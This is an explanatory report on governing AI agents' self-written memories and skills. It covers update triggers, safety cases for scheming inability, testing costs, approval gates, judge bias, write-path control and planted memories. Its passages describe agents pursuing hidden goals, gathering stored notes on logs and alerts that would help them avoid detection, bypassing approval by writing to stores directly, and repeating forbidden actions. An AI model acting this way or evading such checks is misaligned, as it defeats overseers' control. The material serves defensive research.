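| At regular intervals | 76.4% | 50.2% | 92.1% | 12.0% |
| At random | 77.4% | 72.8% | 93.2% | 12.0% |
| When Janus's trigger fires | 81.5% | 72.4% | 93.9% | 12.0% |
| After every update | 80.0% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% |

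On GPQA, testing at random moments produced about half of Janus's gain, so much of the benefit came from testing often. Janus made 173 comparisons on 25 tasks each, or 4,325 by the study's count. The agent has to attempt each task with both memories, so this could mean up to 8,650 attempts. Testing every update would have required only about 38 per cent more testing. On HumanEval, Janus made about six comparisons instead of 50, but there was little accuracy to gain.

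The GPQA result also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0 to −0.1 reduced the number of comparisons from 173 to 152, and accuracy fell from 81.5 to 72.8 per cent, slightly below the result without Janus. A threshold of 0.1 gave 77.4 per cent, and 0.2 gave 82.1. Accuracy shows no steady trend as the threshold rises, which probably reflects a good deal of random variation, so a developer couldn't use these figures to choose a threshold for another agent.

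### How slow drift can pass

Janus's trigger responds to a change of direction, so it can miss a memory that deteriorates steadily in one direction. Suppose an agent's rule is to ask before changing any database. One update limits the rule to shared databases, a second limits it to live services, and a third limits it to cases where the agent is unsure. If the encoder represents these edits as movements in roughly the same direction, the cosine stays positive and all of them take effect untested. Even large edits would go untested, because the cosine measures only the angle. Chen, Dong and colleagues did not test this kind of drift, so it is unknown how often it would happen in practice.

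Unrelated updates might set off the trigger during the drift, and at the rate seen on GPQA they often would. Even then, Janus compares the candidate only with the version just before it, so small losses can add up. With 25 tasks, scores change in steps of four points, so chance largely determines whether Janus rejects an update that lowers accuracy by half a point. The comparison also measures accuracy on past tasks, which may not include one where the agent should have asked permission.

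A developer could add a second trigger based on the distance from the last fully assessed memory, $M_0$:

$$\lVert \phi(\widehat{M}_t) - \phi(M_0) \rVert > R.$$

If each update moves the memory by 0.01 in the same direction and the limit $R$ is 0.20, the twenty-first update triggers an assessment. This catches gradual drift in the text, but a small edit can still change behaviour a lot. Removing the words "local database only" from the migration skill might hardly move a memory with two hundred other entries. The developer would still need a limit on the number of edits and a maximum interval between assessments.

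### The conditions in Anthropic's and DeepMind's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report.

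The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed.

Neither condition mentions memories or skills. A customer's agent with 200 new skills still runs on the same model, so the condition on public releases probably wouldn't apply. The condition on internal models may be broader, because it refers to the risk a deployed model poses and doesn't require new weights. If stored skills made Anthropic's own research agents much more capable, the company could read the policy as requiring an analysis. Both readings are inferences from the wording. The 30 days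 begin only once Anthropic has noticed the greater risk.

The regular report could eventually include the effects of accumulated state, if the evaluations behind it are run with some of that state loaded. The policy requires evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, but its list of what the report should contain doesn't specify what the model should have in memory. At the example company, engineers would produce roughly 13,000 to 26,000 drafts between one report and the next.

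Shorter intervals can also make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's change log that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, having used the time to improve how it drew out the model's abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A rushed test is particularly risky when it supports a claim that a model lacks an ability, since a tester who fails to bring out the ability may conclude that it doesn't exist.

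Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that Google DeepMind also tests its models regularly. They say the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes *alert thresholds*, which give early warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. On this description, a growing skill library would not prompt a test by itself. The margin below the critical level might cover some of the library's effect, but progress in the models would use up the same margin. This, too, is an inference, and DeepMind may have other internal procedures for agents.

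### An expiry date for an inability claim

In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It says that to do this, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind tested the model on proxy tasks and concluded that it lacked the necessary abilities.

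Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that it didn't specify whether the system was only the language model or also included its memory, tools and other software. They described a realistic deployment as having eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model. They argue that memory can build up situational awareness over many sessions, even if the model shows little in a single test.

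The coding agent might store one note about where the company keeps its logs, another about who reviews code and a third about which commands set off an alert. Each note helps with ordinary work, but together they contain much of what the agent would need to know to avoid detection, so it no longer has to work this out itself. Barrett and colleagues support this point by reasoning about possible routes to harm rather than with an experiment, and an agent that has the facts may still be unable to plan with them.

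DeepMind limited its claim to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers consider this too informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on, since planning and awareness also make a model more useful. They ask developers to specify:

- **Re-evaluation triggers**, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats
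- **Monitoring**, including how reports of strange behaviour and near misses will change the estimate of risk
- **Limits of validity**, expressed as a model version, a deployment context and capability thresholds

For the coding agent, an inability claim could cover one model version and one approved store, plus up to fifty further skills that run only in the sandbox, and expire after three months. It would expire sooner if the agent gained network access or the upper bound on its break-in rate exceeded 5 per cent. The reviewers don't propose such numbers, and the evidence needed to justify them would differ between agents.

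It isn't clear that DeepMind should have provided all of this. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. They also had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist. An informal four-month limit is reasonable if the case was only research, but a company relying on a safety case to deploy an agent would need a more precise limit.

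### Safety cases that change with the system

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for frontier AI for focusing on whether a finished system is ready for release and largely neglecting decisions made during development and after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* found that at most a tenth of the 112 studies it reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and managing the system in use. Its templates therefore require each safety case to specify which changes call for new validation.

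*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could keep a safety argument current. Its hypothetical AI assistant can help people cause serious harm, so the developer relies on safeguards such as refusals and account bans. Before release, a red team measures how long it takes to get around them. The developer uses this measurement and estimates of how much effort attackers would make to calculate the additional risk from the assistant. The red team keeps testing after release, and the developer updates the risk estimate with its results.

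The developer has to act before the estimated risk passes the limit, which means allowing for the time it takes to respond. In the example, the response takes a month, so the developer must keep the risk forecast for a month ahead below the limit. The same reasoning can set a trigger for an agent's store. Let $U$ be the current upper bound on its break-in rate, $g$ the expected weekly rise, $h$ the number of weeks needed to test and respond, and $T$ the limit. The developer should act while

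$$U + gh < T$$

still holds. If the bound is 3 per cent and rises by half a point a week, it will reach 5 per cent in four weeks. A developer who needs four weeks to respond has to start now, even though the latest test is well within the limit.

Forecasting from a steady trend is risky because one stored script could suddenly raise the agent's success rate. Clymer and colleagues require a worst-case estimate, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. The equivalent for an agent would be to test it with the most helpful store of memories and skills that a red team could assemble under the approved limits. If the agent still can't break in, the developer can reasonably wait longer before the next assessment.

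### The price of replaying tasks

The gate in the Tencent study by Shang and colleagues attempted 14 tasks three times to measure the effect of a change. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, are a convenient unit of cost. Assume that each attempt uses 0.9 million tokens, because an agent often has to reread its growing transcript at every step. Testing one candidate then takes

$$3 \times 14 \times 0.9 \text{ million} \approx 38 \text{ million tokens},$$

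and testing 14 candidates separately takes about 530 million. The current store needs the same 42 attempts for comparison, but the developer can reuse those results until the store or the tasks change. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, each candidate costs about 38 dollars. For 200 drafts a day, that comes to 7.6 billion tokens and roughly 7,600 dollars.

Even this gives fairly weak evidence, since 14 tasks can't rule out a substantial rate of regressions. A single attempt at each of 300 tasks would use 270 million tokens per candidate. A break-in test with 300 runs would use the same number if each run were equally long. A developer with inability claims about several kinds of attack would need a separate test for each.

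Before replaying any tasks, a developer can use a program to reject badly formatted skills with almost no compute. If a model then reads each draft using 5,000 tokens, a replay would take about 7,500 times as many. Rejecting half of the 14 candidates before replay would reduce the total from 530 million to about 265 million tokens. The developer wouldn't learn whether any of the rejected skills would have worked unless it also replayed a small random sample of them.

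**Batching.** The developer can test several candidates together and test them individually only if the batch fails. If each candidate independently has a probability $p$ of being bad, and a test always detects a bad one, batches of $k$ need on average

$$\frac{1}{k} + 1 - (1-p)^k$$

tests per candidate.

| Share of bad candidates | Best batch size | Tokens per 14 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 104 million |
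| 5% | 5 | 226 million |
| 10% | 4 | 314 million |
| 20% | 3 | 434 million |

Batching takes more testing than checking each candidate separately when more than about 31 per cent of the candidates are bad. In the study of company filings by Ma and colleagues, most proposals never took effect, so batching raw drafts there would probably have wasted tokens. Batching makes more sense after checks that use few tokens have removed most of the bad candidates. Even then, a good skill may mask the harm from a bad one in the same batch, and useful fixes have to wait until the batch is full.

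**Risk tiers.** The developer can test candidates more thoroughly when they could do more damage. Of 14 candidates, ten might be facts about one repository, three might be skills for the sandbox and one might add a new tool. A script checks the facts with negligible compute, and replaying the three skills uses about 113 million tokens. The new tool gets a replay and 300 break-in runs, which together use 308 million. The total is about 420 million tokens, which is less than replaying all 14 candidates would use, and it includes the break-in runs that a uniform replay would leave out.

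The saving depends on putting each candidate in the right tier. An entry stating that the shared database is safe to migrate could be misclassified as a mere fact about a repository, though it could cause more damage than most skills. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it classed its detection rules as content. A developer can reduce this risk by assigning tiers based on what an entry can affect and sending uncertain cases to the stricter tier.

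The example plan for the coding agent combines these methods by testing a week's approved kinds of change together on 400 repair tasks. Attempting every task once uses 360 million tokens in total, assuming the developer can reuse the results for the earlier stores. Adding 300 break-in runs brings the weekly total to 630 million, compared with about 38 billion for replaying all 1,000 drafts separately on 14 tasks. If the weekly batch fails, the developer has to either run more tests to find the cause or leave out the whole batch.

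## Who approves a promotion, and how reliable the approval is

Under the weekly plan for the coding agent, a batch that passes its tests takes effect without anyone reading it. Fixed tests apply the same rule to every draft, but they check only what somebody thought to include, and results from a small test set depend partly on chance. The developer could instead leave the decision to the agent that wrote the drafts, to a second model or to a person. The agent has the most information about how a draft came about, but it may have misunderstood what happened. A second model reads quickly and can judge meaning, though it may miss the same errors as the agent. A person can object for reasons that no test covers, but at five minutes a draft can review only twelve an hour.

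### The agent as its own reviewer

*RSIAgent* (2026) leaves the review to the agent. After a task, the agent drafts changes to its memory and then reviews the whole memory bank, correcting old advice as well as adding new. The system promotes the update only after this review. The prompt forbids the agent to record a failed attempt as a verified success, but lets it decide the content and scope of the memory. The review happens in the same context as the task, so the agent can still see the task record and the verifier's evidence, and no second reader has to work through the transcript. However, the agent can also still see the reasoning that led to any mistake.

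*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure the *Self-Confirmation Trap*. In its example, an airline's rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Later sessions that follow the advice will attempt the same forbidden payment.

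Three annotators read stored lessons from simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, without knowing which method had produced them, and measured how often the lessons endorsed an error the agent had made. The share was 22 per cent when one agent reflected on a single attempt, 11 per cent when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5 per cent with Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), the method that Zhu and colleagues propose.

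### Separate models to act, summarise and check

In EDV, two models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four transcripts and proposes lessons, each with conditions for its use. The first two models then review every lesson separately, and the system stores a lesson only if both approve.

The researchers applied several approval rules to one pool of proposed lessons, of which human annotators had judged 80 per cent correct.

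| Who has to approve | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected | Share of kept lessons that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| First reviewer | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Second reviewer | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
| Both | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |

The two reviewers approved 40 and 32 per cent of the wrong lessons. Both approved the same wrong lesson in 12 per cent of cases, close to the 13 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent, so the two different models had few blind spots in common on this pool. This is weak evidence about other settings, because the pool covers one kind of task and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons it contained. They also warn that the reviewers may keep misconceptions from their own attempts at the task. Neither reviewer reruns a task with the lesson loaded, so a lesson that reads well but misleads the agent can still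 pass.

The vote raised the agent's success rate on the shop tasks by 1.5 percentage points, from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent, and increased the tokens used to build the memory by about 6 per cent. Adding a similar vote to the method in which one model compares its own attempts raised success by only 0.4 points. Having different models attempt the task may therefore matter as much as having them vote. On tasks not used to build the memory, agents using EDV's lessons succeeded 85.1 per cent of the time across three kinds of customer service, compared with 81.1 per cent for the single-model method and 76.4 per cent without memory.

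Correcting a wrong lesson can work better than rejecting it. The researchers selected cases in which the agent retrieved a wrong lesson, then ran them 60 times with the lesson in place, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version. With the wrong lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50 per cent of runs and completed the task in 40 per cent. Without it, the figures were 30 and 55 per cent, and with the corrected version they were 20 and 65 per cent. A gate that can only accept or reject would lose the benefit of a correction such as adding "local database only" to the migration skill. An earlier version of the study, *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), put lessons that only some reviewers approved into private memory instead of the shared store, which limits how far a mistake can spread.

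### Five reports from one source

Agreement among agents is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose five coding agents report that a project's tests need a certain network port, but one of them read this on an outdated wiki page and put it in a shared summary, and the other four read the summary. Assume that the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, and that a report is four times as likely if the claim is true. Five independent reports would give odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, that the claim is true. One report that four agents copied gives odds of 4 to 1, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that it is wrong.

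Qi designed GovMem, a gate that promotes a memory, rejects it or sends it to a person. It groups similar reports into one candidate but records where each came from. Reports that share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event don't count as separate votes. The gate has to read the original event records because a summary may omit the detail that shows two reports are copies.

On synthetic data, 59.7 per cent of the promotions were false under a rule that promoted whatever agents repeated. Under GovMem, 4.0 per cent were false, and 15 per cent of candidates went to review. But Qi built the data around the signals that GovMem checks for. A more informative test used 120 candidates from the project's own reports and 79 recorded agent sessions. People judged 67 of the candidates safe to promote automatically and the other 53 either wrong or in need of review. The counts below are calculated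 from the published rates.

| Policy | Promoted | Promoted but not safe | Sent to review | Safe memories promoted, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 (4.2%) | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 (37.5%) | 65 |
| Review every claim without independent support | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 (49.2%) | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 (69.2%) | 30 |

GovMem reduced false promotions from 39 to one, but mostly by promoting very little. The much simpler rule in the third row sends every claim without independent support to a person and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It made one more mistake than GovMem, but promoted almost twice as many safe memories and sent 24 fewer candidates to review. Qi acknowledges that GovMem doesn't beat this rule, but suggests that GovMem's structured records may still be useful for auditing.

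Most of the simple rule's benefit came from checking whether the evidence was independent. In a breakdown of 83 of the candidates, seven of the 46 with independent support were unsafe to promote, compared with 31 of the 37 whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin.

The error rates are uncertain. Of the 35 candidates that Qi had held back from development, GovMem promoted nine, and one of those was wrong. That is a false promotion rate of 11.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 37.5 per cent. At the company with 200 drafts a day, reading everything would take nearly 17 hours. Assuming the same mix of candidates, GovMem would leave people about 11.5 hours of reading, the simple rule about eight and the GPT-5.5 judge about six. The judge saves the most time, but whether seven bad memories among 72 are acceptable depends on what those memories can affect.

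### How far two human reviewers agreed

Qi also tried the approach on public records of two other coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Two people reviewed 133 candidates selected as hard, high-impact cases. An earlier version of GovMem's policy had promoted 72 of them, 11 had passed a check for verification evidence, and 50 were borderline. The reviewers found none safe to promote automatically. After settling their disagreements, they rejected 114 and marked 19 as needing further review.

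All 11 supposedly verified candidates failed. Their evidence was usually standard output from a testing program, warnings, file listings or the agent's own commentary on its debugging. The check had treated signs that a test had run as proof of the claim. The result shows that a policy can look safe on its developers' own project and fail on other agents' records. It doesn't show that coding agents never write a useful memory, because the 133 were a selected set.

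Before discussing the cases, the reviewers had chosen the same label for 78 of the 133, or 58.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa compares this observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ expected from two people who use the labels equally often but at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.586 - 0.477}{1 - 0.477} \approx 0.21.$$

A kappa of 0.21 is low, since 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or send it for further review, and the reviewers never both wanted to promote the same candidate. Their verdict that these memories should stay out is therefore more reliable than the kappa suggests. The procedure also favoured caution, though, because a disputed candidate could count as safe only if its claim and evidence passed another check.

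Human review is still an uncertain standard for measuring other approvers. GovMem's rate of 3.2 per cent rests on 31 promotions, so changing a single label would double the rate or reduce it to zero. The simple rule depends on deciding which evidence is independent, but when the two reviewers judged the outside candidates, they agreed on the type of dependency only 56.4 per cent of the time. No one has checked the labels against later harm either. Qi prepared 35 tasks to test whether wrongly promoted memories mislead an agent, but had not run them.

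With agreement this low, whether a company repairs a useful draft or throws it away may depend on who reads it. Reviewers should probably decide first whether future sessions may load the text now, and note separately what would fix it. A second reader doubles the work but makes sense for skills that many teams will load. Reviewers who get too many drafts may start approving almost everything, as the change boards in the British financial study did with major changes. It is better to save their time for changes that give an agent more freedom, and let software apply changes that only make its rules stricter, as the Antaḥkaraṇa runtime does.

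### A judge that passes failures

An approver's mistakes also matter after promotion, when a system has to detect harmful skills. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, studied a system that drafts skills from its failures and retires those that don't help, meaning those with at least 24 recorded uses and an observed success rate of 45 per cent or less. Unit tests can determine whether code succeeded, but a language model usually has to judge a research report because it has no single right answer.

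A *false pass* is a failure that the judge reports as a success. Let $p$ be a skill's true success rate and $q$ the share of failures that the judge passes. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the observed success rate is

$$p + q(1-p).$$

A skill that always fails therefore appears to succeed a fraction $q$ of the time. If $q$ is above 0.45, even that skill stays above the limit, and collecting more data doesn't help.

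| Share of failures the judge passes | True success rate at which the system retires a skill |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% or less |
| 20% | 31% or less |
| 40% | 8% or less |
| More than 45% | Never |

Errors that are equally likely in both directions do less damage. If the judge reverses 20 per cent of verdicts at random, a skill that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed 32 per cent of the time. The system still retires it, but needs about 2.8 times as much data to be equally sure.

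To test this, the researchers used a report-writing agent whose work a program checked for correct citations and similar rules, and they changed some of the program's fail verdicts to passes. On a difficult set of 58 tasks, the system retired about seven skills per run for poor performance when the verdicts were correct, and none when 45 per cent of failures were marked as passes. Retirement also almost stopped on two further sets, one of them programming problems, when 70 per cent of failures were marked as passes. An operator who counted only total removals could miss this, because the system also removed skills to stay within its limit of twelve active ones. On another set, total removals fell only modestly, even though almost none were for poor performance.

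The fault may not show in overall scores either. In the two further sets, the agent scored at least as well with the biased verdicts as with correct ones, because both sets produced enough failures for it to keep writing new skills even after losing most of the evidence. The largest fall in any set was 6.5 points, or fewer than two of 28 test tasks, and a separate paired comparison found no clear difference between the libraries. The experiments are good evidence that false passes stop skills from being retired, which also follows from the arithmetic, but only weak evidence that the agent then does worse, partly because its skills had brought no detectable overall gain.

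### Testing the approver with planted defects

Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors before relying on it. They took 155 sound report sections, planted one known defect at a time, and recorded whether each grader detected it. Five kinds of defect broke formal rules, for example by citing a nonexistent source or leaving out the summary. Two kinds changed the meaning but not the format. One reversed a claim, so that growth became decline, and the other altered a digit, so that the sentence misquoted its source.

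| Planted defect | Caught by the program | Flagged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of broken rule | 100% | Often, but with little effect on the quality score for some |
| Reversed claim | 0% | 92.7% |
| Altered digit | 5% | 98.5% |

The program and the model therefore complement each other. The model's quality score barely changed when a section lost its summary or had a broken cross-reference, even when the model flagged the defect. A gate based only on the score could approve such a section.

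The audit also showed that the judge the researchers planned to use passed only about 1 per cent of bad sections but failed about 95 per cent of good ones, the opposite fault to the one they were studying. At those rates, a skill that always succeeded would appear to succeed about 5 per cent of the time, and the system would retire it. Zhang and colleagues count this judge as safe because it keeps retirement working, but they acknowledge that it can hardly tell good skills from bad. An audit therefore needs good examples as well as bad ones, since an approver that rejects everything also has a false-pass rate of zero.

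A developer could audit the coding agent's gate in the same way, by copying skills that people have already approved and planting a defect in each copy. The developer might remove the words "local database only", add a step that deletes a failing test, or change a server address. The approver would receive these copies mixed with untouched drafts. If it caught all of 60 planted defects, it could still miss up to about 5 per cent of such defects in the long run. The same test works for human reviewers, though people who know about it may read more carefully than usual. The test can't measure how often an approver misses a kind of defect that nobody thought to plant.

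### Keeping the agent out of the approved store

An agent that can write to the approved store can bypass approval. For example, a coding agent with a command line can save a file directly to the skills folder, perhaps only because a user asked it to remember something. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* (ICML 2026) describes a design called Mediated Write-Path that prevents this. The running agent has no credentials for writing to the store and can only submit candidates to a single gate. A separate component holds the credentials and saves what the gate approves.

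In the study, a candidate that the gate rejects must leave no stored entry, search-index entry or new version number. In 150 trials of attempted attacks, none of the rejected candidates left any such trace. For comparison, the researchers also wrote candidates to the store first, then applied the same rules and rolled back those that failed. The final store was clean, but the version number had advanced, and another session could have loaded the rejected text before the rollback. Rejected text can also stay in the agent's current conversation and influence its next step. The design feeds the gate's decision back into the agent's working loop, which cut this leakage from 100 per cent of cases to zero.

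Removing the agent's write access forces every candidate through the gate, but the gate can still approve a bad one. In a further test, it saved every harmful entry that came from a permitted kind of source and avoided the forbidden keywords. The migration skill would probably pass for the same reason. The gate also relies on labels that record where a candidate came from. When a fifth of the labels were randomly wrong, it still blocked at least 86.7 per cent of the attacks that depended on labels, but its protection collapsed when an attacker forged the labels. The agent therefore must not be able to write its own labels either.

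Other systems differ in which changes need approval. In *SKILL.nb* (2026), an agent that operates a web browser can keep notes and temporary repairs during a run, but these can change the released workflows only after an offline review. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system in which every new fact on the main route needs an authenticated writer, a policy decision and a receipt. The paper acknowledges that some other routes into the store don't use these checks yet, and that no comparable checks controlled how the system used what it had stored. Feedback could change which memories the agent retrieved, and text could enter the opening of a session, without any approval or record. An agent's behaviour can therefore change even if every entry in its store has passed review.

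### Planted memories that act later

An attacker without write access to an agent's memory can still plant text there by getting the agent to save it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns developers that an agent may read hostile instructions in a web page, a user's message or a tool's output, and save them. The agent then treats the text as trusted memory in later sessions. It may be weeks before the planted text is relevant to a request.

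A single check at entry is therefore not enough. The reviewer doesn't see the later request, and may not see other entries that will change the entry's meaning. The agent may also have gained new tools by the time it retrieves the text. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) proposes three separate checks. The first decides whether an observation may enter memory, and the second whether there is enough evidence to treat it as an established belief. The third examines the memory's origin when the agent retrieves it, and limits what the agent may use it to support. In the coding agent, the last check could allow the agent to use a note from a web page to propose a command, but never as authorisation to run that command on a shared database.

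Developers need records of memory changes for as long as a planted memory could do harm. On Anthropic's platform, each change to a memory creates a version that records which session made it, but Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, except recent versions of memories still in use. A developer who wants to be able to trace a planted memory three months later has to export the history before the 30 days are up.

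### Who approves by default

Most memory systems have no approver in the sense used here. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), they usually treat writing to memory as a fixed procedure for extracting information rather than a decision that someone governs. Recent agent platforms are beginning to store proposed changes separately, but often for only some of the ways an agent's memory can change.

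In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, a developer can attach a *memory store*, a collection of text files, to a session. By default, the agent can read and write to the store, and no one has to approve its changes before they reach other sessions that share the store. The developer can instead attach the store as read-only, in which case the file system blocks any write. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests read-only access for a store that a whole organisation shares and full access for each user's own store.

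The service also offers *dreaming*, which Anthropic has released as a research preview. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream reads one memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a separate store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The dream leaves the original store unchanged, and its output remains a candidate until the developer approves it by attaching the new store to future sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says more loosely that dreaming can update memory automatically or wait for a review. If a developer uses a script to attach every new store, they approve all of the outputs in advance.

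A dream is also harder to review than a single draft. It returns a reorganised store, and a store can hold up to 10,000 memories, so the reviewer has to compare two large collections to find what changed. If a dream fails or the developer cancels it, it leaves a partly written store, which a script should never attach.

With Gemini CLI's Auto Memory, which is off by default, the user decides on each candidate. The background process that drafts the candidates can't edit active memory files, settings or credentials. For a new skill, the user reads the draft and chooses whether to promote it for one project or for all their work. But Gemini CLI lets the main agent save a user's explicit instruction in a memory file without going through the review inbox.

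| Change | What happens by default | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agent writes to its memory store | Takes effect at once | Nobody |
| Claude dream | Goes into a separate store | The developer, by attaching it |
| Gemini CLI Auto Memory, once switched on | Waits in an inbox | The user |
| Gemini CLI saves an explicit instruction | Changes the memory file directly | The user, by giving the instruction |

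Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has more freedom. Nous Research's *Skills System* states that the agent can modify or delete any skill. A guide by an outside firm, Use Apify's *Hermes Learning Loop*, lists commands for viewing, approving and rejecting pending changes, and a switch that turns approval on or off. According to Nous Research, a program with fixed rules marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, unless the user has pinned it or a scheduled job needs it. These rules keep the library small, but they can archive a good skill for closing the annual accounts and keep a harmful one that the agent uses every day.

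A developer can build a stricter arrangement from Anthropic's existing features. The coding agent's sessions would load the approved store as read-only. Once a week, a dream would combine that store with a sample of transcripts to produce a candidate store. The developer would run the held-out and safety tests with the candidate attached, have a person read the differences, and then replace the approved store with it. The sample would be only 100 transcripts, a twentieth of what the company's engineers produce in a day. The agent would also wait up to a week to benefit from what it had learned.
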